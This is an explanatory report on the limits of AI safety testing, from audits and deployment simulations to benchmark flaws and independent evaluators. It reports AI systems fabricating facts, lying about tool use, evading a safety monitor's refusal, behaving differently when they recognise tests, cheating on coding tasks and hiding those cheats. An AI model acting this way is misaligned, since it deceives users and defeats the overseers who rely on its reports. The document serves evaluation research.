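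Anthropic's own audits are larger, with 2,300 sessions per model, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary. The sessions come from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and are scored on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour, according to the same summary. If the two runs of each scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the sessions are equivalent to about 1,530 independent ones by the same calculation, which gives an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate of a behaviour that never appears. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used the audit to compare the model with three earlier ones and called it the company's most aligned model to date on this measure. The audit in a May 2026 Anthropic system card included a category for misleading users, the behaviour most relevant to a tenant.

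These bounds apply to the invented scenarios, not to everyday use. An auditor that looks for failures, and tries again when it finds none, should find more of them than ordinary users would encounter. Audits are therefore good for discovering that a failure is possible and for comparing models under the same conditions, but poor for estimating how often users will encounter that failure.

The result also depends on the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave a Petri auditor extra material to improve its tests. Access to a codebase sometimes reduced the amount of bad behaviour the auditor brought out, and records of the target model's earlier behaviour had no convincing benefit. A clean audit may therefore reflect either a good model or a weak auditor.

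### Tests built from real conversations

To estimate how often a model will fail in use, a tester needs the questions users really ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations with a current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI grades the new model's real conversations in the same way and compares the results with its earlier estimate.

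The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of harmful content, such as harassment or extremism, rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts predicted seven.

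Forecasts of the rates themselves were less reliable. The table shows four kinds of misbehaviour that affect whether users can trust an answer. In "calculator hacking", the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something.

| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
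| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lies about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation anticipated that lies about tools would triple, but it forecast less than half as many fabricated facts as GPT-5.4 produced and underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the test system and the real one, which they say they have since addressed. They had finalized the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real results.

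A forecast that matches the rate measured after release would not show that the measured rate is right, because the same grader scores both. If the grader cannot detect mistakes about Danish rent law, it will pass the same wrong answers before and after release. The forecast will then look accurate, but both figures will omit the errors that tenants cannot see.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to notice it. They assumed that their audit would recognise a new kind once it appeared ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 sampled conversations, the threshold was 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. This is almost seven times the 3/*n* bound, because a tester who does not know what she is looking for needs more than one example. At ten million uses a day, a fault just below the threshold would occur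 almost 290 times a day. They add that a disaster occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Outsiders can use the same method with public data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it using 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates of misbehaviour rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time. A charity could learn something from public conversations, but not enough to distinguish models of similar quality.

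### Which users these tests cover

A sample of real conversations represents only the users whose conversations the provider includes. The OpenAI study covered people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and requests that reach the model through other companies' software. The sample would therefore exclude a tenant's conversation if she uploaded a photograph of her eviction notice or used a legal-advice app built on the model. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the excluded users fare better or worse than those in the sample.

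The GPT-6 Astra system card describes a comparison in which OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own employees. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI warns that the result is mainly informative about internal use. Its employees are also unusually good at judging programs, so they are a poor stand-in for low-information users.

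The card reports separate tests for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm and eating disorders. It also reports a health test designed around clinicians' work. These groups have their own tests because somebody identified a particular risk or need. The tests for users under 18 use difficult cases, and OpenAI says the scores do not estimate how often problems occur in typical use.

OpenAI measured factual accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported an error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on these. This is a sensible way to find difficult questions, but it selects for mistakes that somebody noticed. If a model confidently misstates tenancy law and no tenant ever questions it, that conversation will not be in the test. Reputation and user ratings miss such errors for the same reason. An expert who wrote the questions from scratch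 could include them.

Some results in the card are zeros. In one test, a safety monitor refused the model permission for an action, and the tester checked whether the model tried to get around the refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in the monitor's setup. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. Ruling out a rate of 0.3% with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 independent runs without a failure, and more if the runs share scenarios. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a clarification that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

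### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to find by running more tests, so researchers have tried to predict them from smaller samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much a single run can miss. They sent five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email. When Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

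With so many runs, even rare grading errors matter. A program that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the grading program was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but grading errors could still explain some of the increase for the other models.

Angell and colleagues then estimated these small probabilities with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collected its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered model. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and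 could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for invented facts and sycophancy.

The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that if the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original produces, the estimate can become very unstable or collapse. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. This depends on recognising such answers early, which they do using signals from inside the model.

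Even an accurate estimate of the risk for one question may be a poor guide to the risk for another. Angell and colleagues found that innocent changes of wording could alter the risk by several orders of magnitude. A tenant will not phrase her question as the tester did, so the tester also needs to know how risk varies across questions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed this by studying the riskiest questions in a sample. They estimated the probability that the model would fail on each question, measured how the highest of these probabilities rose with the number of questions, and extended the trend. In their formula, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the model fails once in 10,000 runs on the worst of 100 questions, and once in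 1,000 runs on the worst of 1,000. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −4 to −3, so it has shrunk by a quarter. Shrinking it by a quarter twice more implies that the model would fail about 2% of the time on the worst of 100,000 questions.

Jones and colleagues tested this method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. This is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to compare two similar models. The method relies on the ten riskiest questions in the sample, so a few unusual questions can distort the forecast. It also depends on future questions resembling the tested ones, so it cannot reveal a danger to users whose questions are unlike those in the sample.

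## Where test results stop predicting what users get

A large test on well-chosen questions can still falsely reassure users. The answer key may be wrong, the model may detect the test, the provider may change the system afterwards, or the tester may have a reason to be lenient.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Testing shifts verification from the tenant to whoever writes the answer key, so it protects her only if the key is right. The key should be easy to get right in programming. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a description of a fault in a real program and writes a repair, and hidden tests check the repaired program. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, it had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500.

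OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was that the tests required details the problem description left open. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so correct repairs that used another name failed. OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail, so faults are probably rarer among the other 362, but these 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

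Other faults inflate scores. The test problems come from public code, which developers also use to train models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The best score at the time, 80.9%, therefore partly reflected material the models had trained on.

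OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An AI-assisted review judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and a team of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

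The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The AI-assisted review put only 4.1% in this group. Lax tests are more dangerous for users than overly strict ones, because users receive work that looks finished when it may not be. Testers can also easily overlook them. A review that starts with the problems models fail, as the first audit did, will find tests that are too strict but tends to miss those that accept bad work.

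The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only about 551 tasks were sound or flawed mainly because their tests were too lax. The best model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks with unfair tests or misleading descriptions. It may have guessed what the tests checked for or found the original fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

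Testers can write a reliable answer key when someone can establish the answer without relying on the model, as with a sum, a proof that software can check, the existence of a court case, or the notice period a statute sets for given facts. There is no such key for whether a tenant should accept a payment plan, because competent lawyers may disagree and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. For questions like this, the best a tester can do is ask several lawyers to grade the answer against criteria they agreed on beforehand.

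Even a simple legal answer key can be wrong. Suppose a lawyer writes 500 tenancy questions and their answers but misses a recent change in the law that affects 25 of them. A model that applies the new law scores at most 95%, while a model that applies the old law can score 100%. If the provider trains on these scores, it will train the model to apply the old law.

A second lawyer who answers the questions without seeing the answer key would expose many mistakes in it, though not those that both lawyers make. Disagreements between the two lawyers also help testers estimate and correct for grading errors. To stop models from learning the answers in advance, OpenAI recommends that experts write new questions privately and that trained reviewers grade the answers. This costs more than collecting problems from the internet, and testers must pay again whenever the questions leak or the law changes.

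### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Models estimated how likely each one was to come from a test. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human comparison group would do so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

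Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) instead reports how often the model wrote that it might be in a test, which happened in about 13% of transcripts from automated audits. This probably underestimates its awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The two percentages are not comparable, and newer models have since replaced both of the models tested.

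How far a test result is from the true rate depends on how often the model recognises the test and how it behaves when it does. Suppose a model misleads users in 1% of real conversations but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 13% of tests, the tester measures a rate of 0.87%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 95%, she measures 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. The 3/*n* bound would also be too low by a factor of 20, and more runs would not correct it.

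In the Javanese villages, officials stole less because they knew an audit was coming. Similarly, a model that behaved well because it suspected every conversation was a test would serve its users well. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from real use and behaves worse in real use. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's joint work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. The same work found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses.

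Tests built from real conversations, such as OpenAI's simulations of deployment, remove many of the clues that a model is being tested, because they keep real users' typing errors and missing details. If misbehaviour is much more common after release than in such a test, the model may have detected the test, though other differences between the two settings could also explain the gap. The method is harder to apply to agents that browse websites or edit files, because the tester has to simulate the websites and files to avoid doing damage, and flaws in the simulation give the model new clues.

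A model can also cheat on the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, so the measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts.

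| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest is the most relevant to a user who wants working software, because a program that passes only by cheating is useless to her. It may understate what the model can do, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so users may see more or less cheating than METR did in its test.

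METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, a pre-release test cannot distinguish an honest model from one that has learned to avoid detection, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

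### Differences between the tested system and the one in use

Users usually get a model with a provider's instructions and tools, often with a memory of earlier conversations, and on servers that the provider keeps changing. Each of these can alter the answers while the model's name stays the same.

A model's test score can depend heavily on the tools it is allowed to use. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports a study of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs came from looking up the existing fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked this access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A programmer whose bug has a published fix benefits from a model that can find it, but a programmer with a new bug should expect a success rate closer to the lower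 figure.

Most tests put the complete question in a single message, while users often add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either all at once or spread over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the tasks were spread out. The models tended to guess too early and then rely on the guess. A tenant who mentions in her fifth message that the landlord never signed the notice might therefore get worse advice than a single-message test would suggest.

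Faults can also enter after release when nobody has decided to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. The mistake affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting.

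Deliberate updates carry the same risk, as OpenAI showed in 2025 when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Personalisation can make a model repeat a user's mistaken beliefs, and resellers may substitute a different model or change its settings. A good score on the developer's own service is weak evidence of how any of these versions will perform.

The remedy is to test the service as users receive it, with its usual tools and instructions, and to repeat the test after every change. A tester could also send the service a fixed number of questions each day. If accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the tester would need about 200 independent questions a day for a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. A fault that affects only some requests is harder to detect. If 16% of requests went to a faulty server where accuracy was 60%, overall accuracy would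 fall by only 4.8 points, and the tester would need about 740 questions a day for the same chance.

### Auditors who work for the firms they audit

Even a tester with good methods may find it profitable to report good news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

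The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

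Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better recruitment cannot explain the whole change. The plants responded by polluting less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%, driven by the worst polluters, and adds that Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

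Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Repeat readings would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the measurements. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39% of the plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

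Some of this would be easier when auditing AI. A second tester could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's questions on the same version of the model, at little cost and without a site visit. But pollution auditors could measure each pollutant against a legal limit, while auditors of AI often have to decide for themselves what counts as a failure, so they have more room to be lenient without anyone being able to prove it.

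### Laws and pledges on AI audits

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the law, SB 315, places its heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, independent auditors must check every year whether these companies follow their own safety frameworks. The state's emergency agency and attorney general will get the full report, and the public will see a redacted summary. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, but private citizens cannot sue under the law.

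Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* notes that developers must retain the auditors themselves. Under the old system in Gujarat, plants likewise hired their own auditors, who also had to report to a regulator with real powers to punish the plants. The industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The two concerns are related because a vague standard makes it easier for an auditor to please the client who hired her.

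California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Gujarat certified its auditors and could bar them for false reports, but most still misreported. A register may therefore achieve little unless someone rechecks the auditors' work.

The leading developers have also made voluntary pledges. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside specialists work inside the company as embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

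METR's June report shows how limited the earlier arrangements were. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give METR employee-like access. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, though not to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which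 METR can publicly challenge, but it cannot veto METR's findings. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire will publish findings, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

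Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

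Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access does not meet the pledge. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which lets readers judge how much to trust a favourable report.

Evaluators with full access would still have to make sense of what they find. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Like a tenant with a page of legal advice, the investigators were relying on output they could not easily check, though they were far better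 equipped to notice the problem.

In all these arrangements, the developer still chooses its evaluators. The evaluators also focus more on dangers such as sabotage and loss of control than on ordinary bad advice, so a clean report gives a tenant no reason to think a model knows housing law.

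## How to measure the effect of weak verification on AI behaviour

To find out whether tenants get worse advice because they cannot check it, an evaluator would have to determine whether the same system would have made fewer mistakes on the same task for a user who could check. Comparing the answers that lawyers and tenants receive does not settle this, since lawyers ask different questions and a model may react to their vocabulary or education.

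A researcher can restart a model and ask it the same question as different kinds of user. This comparison shows only what happens within a conversation, but weak verification can also affect a model earlier, through training. Suppose judges who missed errors during training raised a model's error rate on tenancy questions from 20% to 23% for all users. A researcher who asks it the same questions as a lawyer and as a tenant will find no difference, even though weak verification caused three of every 23 errors. To measure the effects of training or of a provider's decisions, she has to compare different models, providers or periods.

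### Changing what the model is told about the user

In the simplest design, the researcher sends a model pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's profile. This measures the profile's whole effect on the answer, whatever the cause. If the profiles differ in several ways, the researcher cannot tell which difference changed the answer. Yousefi and colleagues call their audit of advice on quitting smoking exploratory for this reason, and ask for a follow-up that changes one factor at a time.

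A researcher can come closer to testing whether weak verification changes a model's behaviour by telling the model whether anyone will check its work. *Truthgate* did this with programming tasks in which one visible test accepts only a wrong result, so no honest solution can pass. Every pass therefore counts as cheating, regardless of how convincing the program looks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks under the ordinary instructions. The researcher then added sentences to those instructions one at a time.

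| Sentence added | Tasks with cheating | Stopped cheating | Started cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript for cheating | 8 | 15 | 1 |
| A person will review the work | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| The session is recorded | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Do not write special cases to pass the tests | 1 | 21 | 0 |

All four reductions are statistically significant, and the model did about as well as before on solvable versions of the tasks. This is much better evidence that a real model can respond to an announced check than any simulation that assumes it will. However, the most effective sentence did not mention a check. The other three may have worked by reminding the model of a rule rather than by making detection seem likely, and *Truthgate* acknowledges that its data cannot separate the two explanations. An experiment could do so by stating the rule in every version and varying only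 the check. It would need many more tasks or a weaker statement of the rule, because a model that cheats only once in 60 tasks has almost no room to improve.

The same study offered the model a second tool, falsely described as unrecorded. If the model had moved its cheating to that tool, a warning would be less useful than it seems. The model cheated on four of 60 tasks and never through the second tool. The experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a shift that restored all the original cheating, but only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half that size.

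The wording of the unwatched version also matters. Covas told some agents that researchers were observing, recording and evaluating them, and told others that researchers were not doing so. Both versions contained the same words about monitoring, so a reaction to those words alone could not explain a difference in behaviour between the two groups.

Researchers should also vary what triggers the check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models report which factors mattered to a result. When the report determined what was checked, models tended to leave out more of the factors that mattered. In a simulation with a perfectly rational agent, a minimum rate of checks that did not depend on the report restored honest reporting. A tenant who tells an AI that her lawyer will check only the points it marks as uncertain creates a similar incentive to hide doubt.

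### Changing the judges or the users' tools

To measure the effect of weak verification during training, a researcher can train two copies of one model with the same judges, giving the judges the relevant law for only one copy. Using lawyers for one copy and laypeople for the other would confuse the result, because the two groups may also prefer different styles of answer. Everything else, including the questions and the amount of training, has to stay the same.

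Each training run is a single observation, no matter how many questions the finished model answers. Two runs with identical judges can produce different models by chance, so comparing one run per condition cannot distinguish the judges' effect from chance. Several runs per condition would be expensive with a large model, and results from small models may not apply to large ones.

A variation on this design would test whether a model learns to exploit judges who miss errors. The researcher randomly assigns each question to an informed or an uninformed judge, and adds a label telling the model which kind will score its answer. If the trained model makes more errors on questions labelled "uninformed", it has learned to treat the two differently. Training without labels can show only whether weak judges make a model worse for everyone.

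Field trials vary what users can do. A housing charity might randomly give half of its clients a tool that displays the relevant statute beside each answer, then compare how many mistakes remain in the letters each group sends. A cheaper aid would be to have the model report on its own work. In *Truthgate*, the model disclosed all 55 unscripted cheats when the researcher asked it for a final report on what it had done and why. When nobody asked, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the larger Opus 5.5 disclosed none of 52 cheats.

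This kind of trial measures how much the tool benefits its users, but not whether the model or provider behaves better, since both groups use the same model. If complaints from clients with the tool lead the provider to improve the model, the other clients benefit too, so the trial understates the tool's total effect. To include the provider's response, the researcher would have to randomise whole services that each maintain their own version of a model, much as Olken randomised villages. There may not be enough such services to do this.

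### Changes in rules and undercover purchases

A new law can create a comparison that researchers could not arrange themselves. Illinois will begin to require audits of the largest developers in 2028, and a researcher could ask their models and those of smaller developers the same tenancy questions before and after the requirement takes effect. If the error rate fell from 23% to 18% for the audited firms' models and from 26% to 23% for the others, the difference between the two changes would suggest that audits removed two percentage points of error.

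This calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally, which is doubtful for firms with very different budgets. Firms may also prepare for the audits years before they start. Only a handful of firms will be large enough, so the law's effect would remain uncertain even if thousands of test questions measured each firm's error rate precisely. The audits also focus on safety frameworks rather than tenancy advice. The comparison would be cleaner if a provider introduced a product change, such as links to the sources of legal claims, in one country before another and kept the underlying model the same. In either case, somebody has to save the answers from before the change, because providers withdraw old models.

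A researcher can test whether a provider discriminates between customers by buying its service under cover. She opens several accounts that look like a law firm's and several that look like a tenant's, pays for the same plan on each, and sends identical questions from both groups at the same time. If the tenant accounts get worse answers, the questions cannot be the cause. The provider may be sending tenants to a cheaper model, or it may be passing account details to a model that reacts to them, but she cannot determine the reason from this test alone.

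A provider could recognise 20 new accounts that all ask the same 600 questions, so the researcher would have to spread the questions out, mix them with ordinary conversations, and let the accounts build up a normal history. She should also treat the account rather than the question as the unit of analysis, since a fault in one account may affect everything she sends from it.

### An experiment that separates schooling from the ability to check

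The profile studies left open whether models respond to a user's ability to check or to something else about her. An experiment could separate the two by varying them independently. Each test question would come in four versions, with the same spelling and tone:

- **Schooling:** the tenant mentions either that she has a university degree or that she left school at sixteen.
- **Ability to check:** she says either that her sister, a housing lawyer, will check the answer, or that her sister, a housing lawyer, is away and cannot check it.

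Every version also says that the answer has to be accurate, so a reminder to be accurate cannot explain a difference between versions. Both statements about the sister mention a lawyer, so neither makes the tenant sound better connected than the other.

Half of the questions are easy to check, such as how much notice a named statute requires, and half are hard, such as whether the facts support a defence that the tenant has not mentioned. Before the experiment, laypeople and lawyers try to find the mistakes in a sample of wrong answers. Suppose laypeople catch 80% of errors on the easy questions and 4% on the hard ones, while lawyers catch 95% and 80%. The sister's help raises the detection rate by 15 percentage points on easy questions and 76 on hard ones. A model that takes more care when detection is likely should therefore react to the sister's help mainly on the hard questions.

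These invented results show what an agency effect would look like:

| Tenant | Correct, easy questions | Correct, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, sister will check | 92% | 80% |
| Degree, sister cannot check | 92% | 77% |
| Left school at sixteen, sister will check | 90% | 78% |
| Left school at sixteen, sister cannot check | 90% | 75% |

The agency effect is three points on hard questions and zero on easy ones, at either level of schooling. Schooling makes a two-point difference on both kinds of question, which stereotyping or imitation could explain. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would show a five-point gap on hard questions, but not how much of it was due to weak checking. If the sister made a three-point difference on both kinds of question, the reason might be that her profession makes the conversation more formal.

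A model may also use schooling as a clue to whether a user can check its answers. The researcher should therefore add versions that do not mention the sister. If the schooling gap on hard questions is five points when she is not mentioned and two points when she is, part of the five-point gap may come from the model's assumptions about who will notice mistakes.

The experiment fails if the model does not connect these details with checking. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gives a model three facts about a user and asks it to list everything it can reasonably infer, marking which claims the facts state directly. A researcher could use this probe in a separate conversation to see whether the model predicts that the tenant would discover a mistake, and whether it also infers that someone who left school at sixteen is poor or foreign.

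Another weakness of stated biographies is that few people introduce themselves before asking a question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup was unusual and their biographies caricatured, which may have exaggerated the results. The researcher should repeat the experiment with real conversations in which the user's situation emerges gradually. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instructs a model to rewrite a conversation without identity markers, signs of status or the user's own opinion, while keeping every fact that matters to the answer. Similar instructions could produce two versions of each conversation, one in which a lawyer will check the answer and one in which nobody can. The researcher would need a lawyer to confirm that both versions have the same correct answer, because removing a tenant's nationality, for example, might also remove a fact about her right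 to rent.

Researchers should score correct, wrong and refused answers separately. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% could come from more wrong answers or from more refusals, and refusals are more likely to reflect caution than an agency effect. Researchers should also record whether readers notice the doubts expressed in an answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had people rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response, and most forms of pushback did not reliably convey that the statement was wrong. So an answer that contains a correction may still mislead a reader.

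### How many questions the experiment needs

A difference of three points is easy to miss. Suppose the researcher sends different questions to each group and expects accuracies *a* and *b*. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

questions. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. For accuracies of 80% and 77%, *n* is about 2,940. The two groups together need 5,880 questions, which would cost almost $1.2 million if a lawyer charged $200 to write each one.

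Sending every question in both versions is much cheaper, because a hard question is hard for both groups and only the answers that change provide information. If a fraction *u* of answers go from right to wrong when the sister cannot check, and a fraction *v* go from wrong to right, the researcher needs about

*n* = [1.96√(*u* + *v*) + 0.84√(*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²)]² / (*u* − *v*)²

questions. With *u* at 5% and *v* at 2%, the difference is again three points, but 610 questions are enough, at a cost of about $122,000.

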